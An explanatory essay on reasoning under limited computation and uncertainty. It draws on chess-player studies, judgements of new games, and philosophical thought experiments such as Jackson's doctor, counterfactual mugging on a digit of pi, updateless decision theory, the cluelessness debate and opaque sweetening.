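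*Science of Chess*, a column on chess.com, explains how the value of further thought was estimated. The chess engine Stockfish chose its best move after looking one move ahead, and again after looking 15 moves ahead. The deeper search was then used to evaluate both moves, and the difference between their expected scores was the value of thinking further. If the shallow choice leads to an expected score of 0.5 and the deeper choice to 0.7, further thought is worth 0.2. If both searches choose the same move, it is worth nothing.

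Russek and colleagues found that players thought longer in positions where this difference was larger. They also thought longer when they had more time left, especially where computation was more valuable. In this respect people behave roughly as they should under the theory of valuable computation, even though they aren't told what the engine would find.

The measure has a weakness, because it values thinking by what Stockfish would gain. A player who has no hope of finding a deep combination gains nothing by looking for it, even if Stockfish would gain a great deal. In the earlier example with moves A and B, this amounts to assuming that q, the probability that further thought finds the winning line, is close to 1. Skill should affect q, and *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that more expert players of a board game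 planned further ahead.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes an analysis of professional tournaments in which moves that took longer were worse on average, even when positions were equally difficult. A Silicon Canals article on what appears to be the same research adds that players with more total time made better moves, but that within a game they did worse on the moves they spent longest on.

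Both patterns can occur even if thinking always helps, because players decide when to stop. Suppose a player moves within a minute in positions that look clear to her, and is right 90% of the time. In positions that confuse her, she would be right 40% of the time after one minute and 60% after ten, so she takes the ten minutes. Her slow moves will be right less often than her quick ones, even though the extra time raised her success in the confusing positions by 20 percentage points. Holding the engine's measure of difficulty constant does not remove this effect, since a position may confuse one player and not another.

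The headline's claim that longer thinking leads to worse decisions therefore does not follow from the comparison of moves. A player deciding whether to keep thinking needs to know what another minute would add in her present position. Players with more total time got better results, which is more relevant to that question and suggests that extra time helps.

### Judging games before playing them

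Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, described new games in the style of Connect Four or tic-tac-toe and asked people how fair and how fun the games were. Participants had about a minute to think and had never played them.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced these judgements with a model that imagines a few partial games and hardly looks ahead. Even a few imagined games can be informative. If one side wins 70% of games between ordinary players, it will be ahead in about 90% of samples of nine complete games.

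Experiments with human players estimate how a game will go between people of limited skill, which can differ from the result under perfect play. If both players try to make the same kind of line and can place a piece on any empty space, strategy-stealing shows that the second player has no winning strategy. On a large board, such a game may still be nearly fair for beginners, and someone deciding whether to play needs to know how beginners fare.

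Collins and colleagues (2025) developed the model further in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* and called it the Intuitive Gamer. In one of their studies, 246 people rated how fun games would be before playing them. The model predicted these ratings from how balanced a game was, how long it lasted, and how much better strategic play did than haphazard play. Its ordering of the games generally agreed with people's.

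Comparing strategic with haphazard play gives a rough estimate of how much thinking about the game as a whole is worth. The ratings suggest that people have some sense of this value long before they could work out a winning strategy. ICLR's *Game Reasoning in Humans and Machines*, a summary of a conference talk on this research, describes people as "systematic and adaptively rational" in judging new games and playing them for the first time. This description means that people use limited thought sensibly, which is compatible with the many errors in the race experiments.

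### What players want and believe

To call a choice a mistake, a researcher has to know what the player wanted. Levitt and colleagues showed how easily a researcher can misjudge this by having their chess players also play the centipede game. Two players take turns either stopping the game or passing. If the first player stops at once, she gets $4 and the other player gets $1. Each pass doubles the total, but if the opponent then stops, the player who passed gets less than she would have by stopping. At the sixth and last decision, the second player can stop and take $128, leaving the first player $32, or pass and take $64, leaving her $256.

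Backward induction implies that the first player should stop immediately. The second player would do better to stop at the last decision, so the first player should stop just before that, and so on back to the start. But only 4% of the first players stopped at once. Of the 15 people who had played both races perfectly, and so evidently knew how to reason backwards, ten had the chance to stop at the first decision, and none took it.

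First players who passed at the start earned $44.85 on average, compared with the certain $4 they gave up. Someone who expected opponents to pass would maximise her expected earnings by passing too, so this behaviour fits the expected-value account but not backward induction.

The last decision is different because the opponent has no further move, but 37% of players who got that far still passed and gave up $64. They may have wanted to reward an opponent who had been generous to them. One grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy, but regarded his opponent as a friend he could trust. Such players could still be maximising expected value if they also cared about their opponent's payoff.

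Other chess players have behaved differently. In an earlier experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, 69% of the chess players stopped at the first decision, including all 26 grandmasters who had the chance. Levitt and colleagues' results therefore do not establish how chess players in general behave in this game. Errors are easier to interpret in the races, because the winner gets the whole prize and generosity is not a problem. In online chess, by contrast, someone who plays a quick, inferior move may want to finish the game.

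Even if a player only wants to win, her move reveals little about her credences. In Gneezy and colleagues' first round, 41% of first moves were correct. We would expect this rate if about 12% of players knew the answer and the rest chose at random among three moves, or if nobody knew the answer but everyone had a slight tendency to choose the right move. A player whose credences in the three moves are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 should choose the first, and so should a player who is certain that the first is correct. To distinguish between these players, researchers would have to ask for probabilities or offer bets at different odds.

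These experiments also don't directly show how people ought to choose. If most players accept the first adequate move, that is no reason to think they should. A player who departs from a standard may know something the standard leaves out. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared people's chess moves with those of an engine of similar strength and found that departures from the engine's choices could lead to better results. Whether a particular player should have searched longer depends on how likely she thought she was to find a better move and what she would have given up by searching. The record of a game includes neither of these, only her move and the time she took.

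## Thought experiments that set the agent's estimate against another standpoint

An observer can judge a move against several states of knowledge. A player who misses a forced win has chosen badly by the standard of a tablebase, but she may have chosen well given her credences and the three minutes left on her clock. These standards are hard to separate in game records, but the designer of a thought experiment can specify exactly what the agent knows.

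### Beating Karpov

Objective consequentialism holds that people always ought to do what will in fact have the best consequences. Critics often complain that nobody can know which action that is. *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (Howard-Snyder, 1997) turned this complaint into an argument by adding the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do ("ought" implies "can").

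Howard-Snyder's analogy is a chess game against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion. An ordinary player can make any legal series of moves, and at least one series would beat him, given how he would in fact reply, yet the player cannot beat Karpov. In the same way, Howard-Snyder argues, we can perform each of the actions open to us, and one of them has the best consequences, but we cannot produce the best consequences. She concludes that it is false that we ought to produce them.

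The argument depends on what it takes to be able to do something. Howard-Snyder holds that you are able to do something only if trying to do it makes success significantly more likely. The tennis player Pete Sampras could ace most opponents, although he did not succeed every time, while a beginner who stumbles on the chess moves that beat Karpov is only lucky. She cites Mark Brown's logic of ability, in which two inferences fail. You can draw a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but it does not follow that you can draw a red one at will or that you can draw a black one at will. And if you happen to draw the ace of spades, it does not follow that you were able to draw it.

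Andrew Cortens objects that the argument proves too much. People sometimes don't know which moral theory is correct, so by the same reasoning they would be unable to do what they ought to do, and it would be false that they ought to do it. Howard-Snyder replies that such complete ignorance is rare and often the person's own fault, and that an earnest attempt to do the right thing almost always makes success more likely, whereas an earnest attempt to beat Karpov hardly helps.

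Erik Carlson raised two further objections in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999). First, he doubts the claim that people typically cannot produce the best consequences. Suppose that a particular series of 40 moves would beat Karpov. A player can make those moves, and making them would amount to beating him, so whether she "can" beat him seems to depend on how we describe the act. Second, Carlson argues that even if she cannot produce the best consequences in some sense, objective consequentialism does not require her to do so in that sense. It requires a particular act, such as making these 40 moves, rather than following the instruction "produce the best consequences".

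Andrić (2016) concludes that neither of Carlson's objections succeeds but that Howard-Snyder's argument fails anyway. He argues that objective consequentialism is compatible with "ought" implies "can", and he analyses inability that comes from ignorance as a special kind. There is some reason to treat it separately, since a friend could enable the player to beat Karpov by whispering the right moves but could not enable her to lift a car that way. A defender of objective consequentialism could therefore say that the "ought" implies "can" principle rules out only obligations to do what people could not do even with full information.

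This defence makes "ought" much less useful to the player. Telling her to "make the 40 moves that beat Karpov" helps her no more than telling her to "do whatever the winning strategy prescribes". Howard-Snyder accepts that objective consequentialists can deny that guiding action is a crucial role of a moral theory. If they do, the player needs some other standard for choosing her next move.

### An option the agent knows is not the best

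In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Suppose that partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100, and death −1,000:

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
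|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The doctor should prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug and thinks B has an even chance of being the best. With these values, she should switch to B only if her credence that it is the cure rises above about 0.98.

The same reasoning applies when someone is uncertain about a mathematical fact. Suppose a player in the last round of a tournament will receive £1,000 for a win, £800 for a draw and nothing for a loss. One move forces a draw. She knows that one of two sharper moves wins by force and the other loses by force, but she has no time to work out which. If she thinks they are equally likely to win, each has an expected value of £500, so she should take the draw, even though she knows that a better move exists.

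Howard-Snyder warns that her difficulty may also affect subjective consequentialism, which judges actions by what the agent believes, because an agent may have no good reason to think that any given action has the best consequences. Jackson's doctor is in this position and still chooses well. The difficulty arises only for a version that tells people to do what they believe is best, since an agent can maximise expected value without believing that any particular action is best.

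The doctor can still use a better-informed standpoint, but she should do so by averaging the values that a fully informed doctor might give each drug, which leads to A. If she instead asks which drug a fully informed doctor would be most likely to choose, the answer is a tie between B and C.

### A bet on a digit of pi

An agent can also evaluate a choice from a less informed standpoint, such as her own before she did a calculation. Decision theorists test this approach with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A coin toss determines what happens in the original version, but the online post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the coin with the millionth digit of π.

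A reliable predictor looks up the digit. If it is odd, the predictor pays you $10,000, provided that you would have paid $100 if it had been even. If it is even, the predictor asks you for the $100. Before doing any calculation, you have a credence of 0.5 that the digit is odd, so a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

You then calculate the digit and find that it is even. Paying will now cost you $100 and bring you nothing.

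If you could have bound yourself beforehand, you should have. The policy of paying is better than refusing as long as your credence that the digit is odd is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. The post uses this to argue that you should pay even if you never bound yourself:

1. Suppose that an agent cannot calculate the digit but must write a program to face the predictor in its place. The program will be able to calculate the digit.
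2. The agent needs to decide only one thing, which is whether the program should pay when asked.
3. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent that bets on digits of π at even odds should accept.
4. A good decision theory tells agents to do what they would have committed themselves to doing. The agent should therefore pay when it faces the predictor itself, even after calculating that the digit is even.

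The first three steps are not strange, but the fourth is controversial. It has some appeal even where no one makes an explicit prediction. *Embedded Agency* describes a game in which Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then judges how likely it is to be high. Suppose she loses $100 if he is sure that it is high, $25 if he cannot tell, and nothing if he is sure that it is low. When she draws a low card, she saves $25 by showing it. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will take a hidden card to be high, and she will lose $50 on average. If she always hides her card, she loses only $25, because Bob learns nothing from a hidden card.

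### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai, who devised the problem that led to the π version, proposed a theory that always pays. It became known as updateless decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines a theory as updateless if it selects a whole decision rule without conditioning on what the agent observes. In simplified notation:

Ordinary choice: after observing o, pick the act a with the highest E[U | a, o].

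Updateless choice: pick the rule π with the highest E[U | π], then do whatever π prescribes for o.

Here U is utility and π is a rule that gives an act for each possible observation.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai treats the agent as a program, S, which receives all its memories and observations as an input and must return an output. The procedure is:

1. Describe each way the world might be as a program that runs S somewhere inside it.
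2. For each output S could return, estimate how these world programs would then run. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies the probabilities.
3. Return the output with the highest expected utility across all the world programs.

S never discards the worlds that its observations seem to rule out. In his version of the coin problem, the agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 in one world and $10,100 in the other, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. Paying again gains an average of $4,950.

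An updateless agent can still learn. In Wei Dai's other example, the agent must predict each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best rule is to give red a probability equal to the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. The agent chooses this rule at the start and gives the same answers as an agent that updates after every draw. The two kinds of agent differ only when an action in one possible world affects what happens in another.

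The extension from coins to digits of π assumes that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. Wei Dai calls this assumption "a temporary placeholder" until someone solves the problem. The mathematical intuition subroutine is also a placeholder, since he doesn't explain how it should arrive at its probabilities.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a further gap. To evaluate a rule π, an updateless agent has to suppose that its own program outputs π. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so if the program actually outputs something else, the agent must reason from a contradiction, and the usual formula for a conditional probability divides by zero. They ask which laws of logic would fail in such a case and how the failure would affect other statements, and they leave open whether a satisfactory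 answer exists. *Logical Induction*, published a year later, gave a method for assigning credences to unproved statements, but the method does not make decisions and is impractical, according to the paper.

### Whether to ignore mathematics one knows

Someone who pays after a coin toss can say that the coin could have landed the other way, but the millionth digit of π could not have been different. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that once the agent has calculated the digit, being asked for $100 looks like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. To keep paying, the agent must forever care about impossible worlds in proportion to the credences it held when it knew less.

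It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. An adult who can calculate the millionth digit of π was once a child who did not know that π begins with a 3. If last week's standpoint can require her to pay $100, a supporter of the theory needs to explain why her childhood standpoint cannot require her to honour a bet on the first digit. *Embedded Agency* adds that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. In most games, a player who could do that would have no logical uncertainty left.

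Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* disagreed about whether an agent should treat logical facts differently from empirical ones. One imagined a safe that opens only when someone solves a mathematical problem. To this commenter, not knowing what is inside felt exactly like not knowing the solution, so applying different rules to the two seemed odd. Another argued that an updateless agent learns which of its possible worlds it is in from ordinary observations, but learns what those worlds are like from a calculation. On this view, the agent should reassess its whole strategy after a calculation, and in this puzzle it should probably refuse to pay.

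A third commenter doubted that the problem is well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor must work out what the agent would have done after correctly calculating that it is even, which is impossible. The post's author accepted a suggestion that the predictor could check whether "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". This makes the prize depend on which facts are easy to prove, and Wei Dai asked why an agent should lose the money merely because the digit's value happens to have a very short proof.

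The case for paying is much stronger if the agent expects many such offers, each about a different digit. Over a hundred offers, about half the digits will be odd, so an agent known to pay will earn roughly 50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000, while one known to refuse will earn nothing. As long as the predictor judges the agent by its general habits, each payment helps the agent win money on other digits, so it has a reason to pay even if it does not care about impossible worlds. This reason does not apply if there is only one digit and the agent already knows it.

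Whether an earlier standpoint has authority over a later one is a general question about choice over time. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) describes a view called time-slice rationality, which treats a person at two times as two decision-makers. The earlier one should bind the later one if she can, but otherwise the later one has no duty to carry out the earlier one's plans. Arntzenius and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Eve and the apple. On the time-slice view, you should sign a contract to pay if you haven't yet calculated the digit, but you should refuse to pay if you calculated it without signing.

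Many people feel that an agent who changes course like this is irrational. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain this feeling without appealing to rules that bind a person over time. Someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back looks foolish. Doody suggests that we want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and that a series of choices strikes us as irrational when the person missed a chance to hide something unflattering. If he is right, our discomfort with the agent who refuses to pay is weak evidence that she ought to.

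### Whether the better decision theory is the one that wins

Supporters of paying often argue that agents who pay end up richer, and that a rational agent should win. But which agent ends up richer depends on how we count. The agent who pays is $4,950 ahead when we average over even and odd digits at the original credences, while the agent who refuses is $100 ahead given that the digit is even. Choosing between these counts means choosing a standpoint, so we cannot use them to decide which standpoint is right.

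Clifton and DiGiovanni make a more general argument that winning cannot select the norms of rationality. They consider four things it might mean.

It might mean avoiding strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative, but this rules out very little. A player who values a £100 ticket on White at £20 and one who values it at £80 can both avoid sure losses, as long as each player's other prices are consistent with that value. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that even someone who uses a set of probabilities instead of a single probability can avoid sure losses.

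Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run, as a logical inductor does. But guarantees of long-run success require unlimited attempts and results the agent can observe. They do not help with a decision the agent faces only once, or one whose consequences are permanent.

A third meaning is doing what has worked before. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that past success matters only if the causes behind it are still at work. Someone's gut feelings may be reliable about people but useless about the stock market. Past success alone cannot justify beliefs about which causes will carry over, because we would then have to ask whether the causes of that success are still at work.

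People sometimes reject a theory because it recommends behaviour that seems obviously wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this hard to reconcile with judging actions by their consequences, because it treats an intuition about the action as an independent test.

They conclude that we also need principles that do not derive from performance. One is Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Defending the razor by its record is circular, because "simple hypotheses succeed until tomorrow and then fail" fits that record equally well.

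A fair reply is that few people treat avoiding sure losses as a complete guide to anything. Winning also works well as a test when everyone agrees on the score and can play again. Leela's designers could compare networks by counting points once they had chosen the opponents, the time limits and the value of a draw. Nobody has settled the equivalent choices for the predictor and its single digit.

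### The verdict of an idealised self

In 2026, a debate about charity turned on what a much better reasoner would conclude. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, asks what could justify preferring action A to action B on impartial altruistic grounds, which count everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live. His argument has three premises:

- *Normative.* It is not enough that A seems good. We need to "expect", in some sense, that idealised versions of ourselves who could take account of all the possible consequences would assign A the higher expected value.
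- *Conceptual.* If our understanding of the possible consequences is too coarse, we have no argument for expecting that value to be higher for A, higher for B, or equal.
- *Empirical.* Our understanding of the consequences of any action, over the whole future, is in fact that coarse.

So no one has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni notes that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

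He puts "expect" in quotation marks because he does not think we ourselves need literal expected values. Jackson's case shows why the word matters. If prescribing A required the doctor to think an idealised self would probably rank A above B, she could not justify it, since the chance of that ranking is only 50%. The premise is more plausible if it concerns the average of the values the idealised self might assign.

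The premise also has to cover what the actual agent will do next. In White's earlier choice between moves A and B, an idealised self who took over the game would expect more from A, which probably leaves a win on the board. But White will be playing the rest of the game herself, so the idealised self should count her later mistakes among the consequences, which makes B the better move if she cannot tell the lines after A apart. DiGiovanni's wording allows for this because it refers to all the consequences of each action. (An idealised self might also have no preference between the two actions, which is a separate difficulty.)

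### A bound on the chance of a reversal

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) replies that much of the problem is logical uncertainty. Suppose you know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that producing the same calories from smaller animals means that animals spend more total days on factory farms. Someone then points out that a campaign against beef could increase the total number of those days. They have given you the result of a calculation you had not done, but no new evidence, so a logically omniscient reasoner would have learned nothing from it.

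West models this kind of reflection with a few quantities. V\* is the amount by which the idealised self would value A above B, and v is your present estimate of it. As you think, you produce a series of estimates v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. West assumes that this series is a *martingale*, which means that you cannot predict the direction of the next change:

E[next estimate, given what you have worked out so far] = present estimate

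This is the constraint suggested earlier for Good's evolving probabilities. West defends it by pointing out that without it, a bookmaker who knew how you would change your mind could make money from you. West compares this to the way logical inductors avoid exploitation. But logical inductors do so only in the limit, so the comparison does not show that anyone's estimates behave like this today.

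R is the expected total of the squares of all future changes in your estimate. For a martingale, this equals the variance of V\* around v, because the changes are uncorrelated. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability that V\* has the opposite sign to v:

P(reversed verdict) ≤ 1/(1 + v²/R)

Suppose your estimate of how much better A is than B has gone from −20 to 20, then to 0, then to 10. The changes were 40, 20 and 10, so you expect the next ones to be about 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, in either direction. Then v = 10 and

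R = 5² + 2.5² + 1.25² + … ≈ 33.3

so v²/R is 3, and the chance that full reflection would reverse your preference is at most 1/4. The true chance may be much lower. If each change really were half the size of the last, the remaining changes could not add up to more than 10, so they could never make B better. The bound is higher because it must hold for every pattern of changes with the same R.

It can be right to act on an estimate despite a high chance of reversal. The player who could take £800 for a draw values it £300 above either sharp move. A full calculation of one of these moves would show that it is either £200 better than the draw or £800 worse. R is therefore 500², or 250,000, and the bound is 0.74. The actual chance of a reversal is 0.5, but she should still take the draw.

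The martingale assumption implies that the average value of V\* is v. So if v is positive, you expect the idealised self to value A more highly on average, which satisfies DiGiovanni's normative premise without the bound. He would deny that you have such a v. He argues that when considerations point in different directions and nothing determines how to weigh them, any precise number is arbitrary, and an intuitive best guess is just one more piece of evidence to weigh.

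### Whether R can be trusted on unfamiliar problems

To calculate the bound, you have to estimate R from your own history of changing your mind. West assumes that people first think of the considerations their own worldview ranks as most important, so later changes of mind tend to be smaller. He compares this to the chess engine Stockfish, which uses how often its preferred move has changed to help decide how long to search. In his example, the engine switches from a knight move to a bishop move in the 16th round of search and back in the 18th. It stops at the 20th, once the knight move has ranked first for three rounds.

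Pedro Afonso, commenting on West's essay, objected that such rules work in chess because engines have learned from huge numbers of games, so new positions resemble old ones, but that the future may not resemble the past in this way. West replied that Cantelli's inequality requires no assumption about the distribution of changes, but he conceded that the estimate of R depends on that distribution and deserves some scepticism.

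The concession matters because the bound is sensitive to R. If each future change in the example above were three times as large as expected, R would be nine times as large and the bound would rise from 25% to 75%. If each change were also equally likely to go either way, the true chance of a reversal would rise from zero to one in three. Three past changes are little evidence against future changes being that large.

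Even in chess, a stable estimate can be badly wrong. Leela once spent nearly all of a very long search on one wrong move and missed a forced checkmate. Similarly, a person whose opinion has been stable for years may have been reconsidering the same few arguments.

We also have reason to doubt that uncorrected estimates form a martingale. The option that looks best tends to be overrated, as with White's three equally good moves, so its estimated advantage tends to fall with more thought. West can answer that you should correct for this now, but on an unfamiliar problem you have little record of past errors to guide the correction.

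West accepts that the bound may not be small, and that his argument concerns a person's own model of the world, which may be mistaken. In his example of choosing between two research projects, he would consider last which one his friend Bob finds cooler, but that could turn out to matter most if Bob became an influential politician. An idealised self who could consider every consequence might start with Bob. The opinion West expects to settle on can therefore be far from the verdict that DiGiovanni's premise is about.

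They also disagree about the historical evidence. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, West asked for the clearest example of a new consideration reversing a confident judgement. DiGiovanni offered the switch from beef to smaller animals as an example. West answered that he had encountered this argument early on, perhaps in an essay from 2007, and that discussions among effective altruists have mostly become more precise over the past decade without taking large, unexpected turns. DiGiovanni replied that people may have given a risk too little weight because they knew of it only vaguely, and he counts this in favour of his argument.

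Another participant thought a decade was too short a test for claims about the distant future. She mentioned gunpowder, whose inventors were apparently looking for a way to live forever and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. West found such historical examples less compelling than they first appear, but agreed that reversals could still come even though none had been found so far.

DiGiovanni limits his claim that people are clueless to comparisons that depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that the boundary is unclear between problems on which we can trust a best guess and those on which we must suspend judgement. A four-piece endgame clearly belongs to the first group, since a player can check her record against a tablebase. We have no such record for guesses about the total effect of a charitable donation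 on the distant future.

West's essay was one of 76 entries in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it made the shortlist but did not win, and that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges, so the outcome is weak evidence of who is right. As a more informative test, West has proposed running a chess engine with different stopping rules and measuring how much its play suffers. He accepts that his analogy is weaker if the engine plays well only with a precisely tuned rule, because nobody knows how to tune such a rule for doing good.

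## Thought experiments with prizes that cannot be ranked

In most of the cases so far, a better-informed agent could have ranked the options. Jackson's doctor, for example, would know what to prescribe if she learned which drug was the cure. But some philosophers think a person can know everything relevant about two options and still be unable to rank them.

### The small-improvement test

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes someone choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither life seems better than the other. They don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, any improvement to one would make it the better life, but an extra $1,000 in salary doesn't seem to do that.

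The philosopher Joseph Raz turned this observation into a test in 1986. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. If A⁺ is a slightly improved version of A, the typical pattern is:

A⁺ is better than A, but neither A nor A⁺ is better or worse than B.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield give a low-stakes example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none after the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents.

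Some philosophers use the word in a weaker sense, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, in which oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal but nobody can say how much better. Philosophers also disagree about what produces the pattern in Raz's test. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, list three accounts: that the options cannot be compared, that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, or that it is indeterminate which of those three holds. They add that the difficulty does not seem to be a lack of knowledge. Their example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the French resistance and caring for his mother. Experts could not have told him which duty was more important.

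People with such gaps in their preferences risk losing money. Someone who owns A may swap it for B, pay ten cents to improve B to B⁺, and then swap B⁺ for A. She then has A again but ten cents less. Bales and colleagues suggest that she might avoid this by making plans or taking her past choices into account.

### Two boxes and a dollar

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) asked how someone with such a gap should choose under uncertainty. In his puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains prize A and which contains prize B. The player has no preference between the prizes, even if one comes with an extra dollar. She sees a dollar go into one of the boxes and may then take either.

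Our version replaces the coin with a distant digit of π that the player has not computed. In it, A is a piano and B is a sailing boat.

| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | piano + $1 | boat + $1 |
| Right box | boat | piano |

If her credence that the digit is odd is 0.5, the right box offers an even chance of the piano or the boat. The left box offers the same chance plus a dollar, so it seems she should take it. But if she knew the digit, she would have no preference between the boxes, because she would be choosing either between a piano with a dollar and a boat, or between a boat with a dollar and a piano.

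### Arguments for taking the dollar

Hare supports taking the dollar by comparing his puzzle with a simpler one. A single box contains A or B, depending on a coin toss, and the player may take it with or without a dollar. She should obviously take the dollar. These two options offer the same prizes with the same probabilities as the two boxes in the original puzzle, so if only prizes and probabilities matter, she should take the dollar in both games.

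He developed this idea into a theory called *prospectism*, which considers every way of completing the player's preferences so that all the prizes are ranked. An option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of these complete rankings. Every ranking must respect her preference for an extra dollar with the same prize. So, writing u for utility,

½u(A + $1) + ½u(B + $1) > ½u(A) + ½u(B)

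on all of them, and she must take the box with the dollar.

Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends the same choice with a principle that does not require utilities. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every possible prize, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it is more likely to do so. The left box stochastically dominates the right one. For example, the left box has a 50% chance of yielding something at least as good as a piano with a dollar, while the right box has no chance.

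Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the principle with money. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Anyone who likes money should choose the first, even though the second pays more on tails. The first offers the same chances of larger amounts, and it does not matter which side of the coin pays which amount.

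### Arguments for deferring to the informed self

Hare leans towards prospectism but also gives an argument against it. The player knows that she would find either box acceptable if she were fully informed, so it should be permissible for her to defer to that judgment. Miriam Schoenfield argued for a similar conclusion in 2014. Her reason is that the point of choosing well is to get good outcomes, and the player is already certain that the box with the dollar will not give her a better outcome than the other box.

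Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an option is permissible if its result is no worse than that of any alternative, however the world turns out. The right box meets this condition whether the digit is odd or even. In the game with one box, leaving the dollar behind gives a worse result either way, so on their view the two games differ.

They also reject the simple argument that the dollar is a reason to take one box and there is no reason to take the other. Suppose a coin toss again decides which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop, and the right box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, each box also gets a suit. The player strongly prefers a suit with the casual voucher to everything else, and only the left box can contain that combination, so she should take the left box. Yet if we list the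 items separately, both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the dollar differs. This shows that we can't judge an option by listing its parts, but it doesn't count against prospectism or stochastic dominance, which compare whole outcomes.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that we should not always defer to an informed self, even when we know what it would think. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can still be right for her not to bet. Jackson's doctor is in the same position when she prescribes a drug that she knows is not the best.

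They also explain why the dollar matters even though no final outcome is better overall. Suppose one prize is a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and the other is a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Each option gives an even chance of each career, so fulfilment balances out between the options. Money would too, except that one option pays a dollar more.

Their main argument is a proof. They call a person *coin-flip indifferent* between two prizes if, given an even chance of each, she doesn't care which side of the coin yields which prize. Let N be an empty box, which is worse than the piano and the boat in every respect. The player can rank N against either prize, so there is no special reason to doubt that she is coin-flip indifferent between the piano and N, and between the boat and N. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

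| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | piano | boat | N |
| 2 | N | boat | piano |
| 3 | boat | N | piano |
| 4 | boat | piano | N |

Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping N with a prize. The third outcome stays the same, so it should not affect the comparison. The player should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so between the first and the last. The first and last gambles differ only in which of the first two states yields the piano and which yields the boat, so she must be coin-flip indifferent between the piano and the boat. Swapping the prizes between the boxes therefore makes no difference to her, and an extra dollar is an improvement, so she should take the dollar.

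A defender of deference has to reject one of the steps. The assumption about N is the easiest to challenge because it resembles the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the assumption covers only prizes the player can rank, and that rejecting it would mean giving up nearly all reasoning from probabilities. Their answer seems right, and it makes the case for the dollar stronger than the case for deferring.

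### The price of unrankable prizes

Anyone who takes the dollar and also accepts incommensurability faces a further problem. Tarsney and colleagues discuss Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This is weaker than Competitiveness because it compares outcomes across all states instead of state by state. It allows the player to prefer the left box, since a piano with a dollar is better than a piano alone.

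They then describe two lotteries that affect two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
| Second lottery | both are artists with slightly better lives | both are bankers |

The second lottery gives each person the same even chance of the two careers, but with a slightly better life as an artist, so it is better for both. But if the two careers are incommensurable, neither outcome of the second lottery seems better than either outcome of the first. Negative Dominance then implies that the second lottery is not better.

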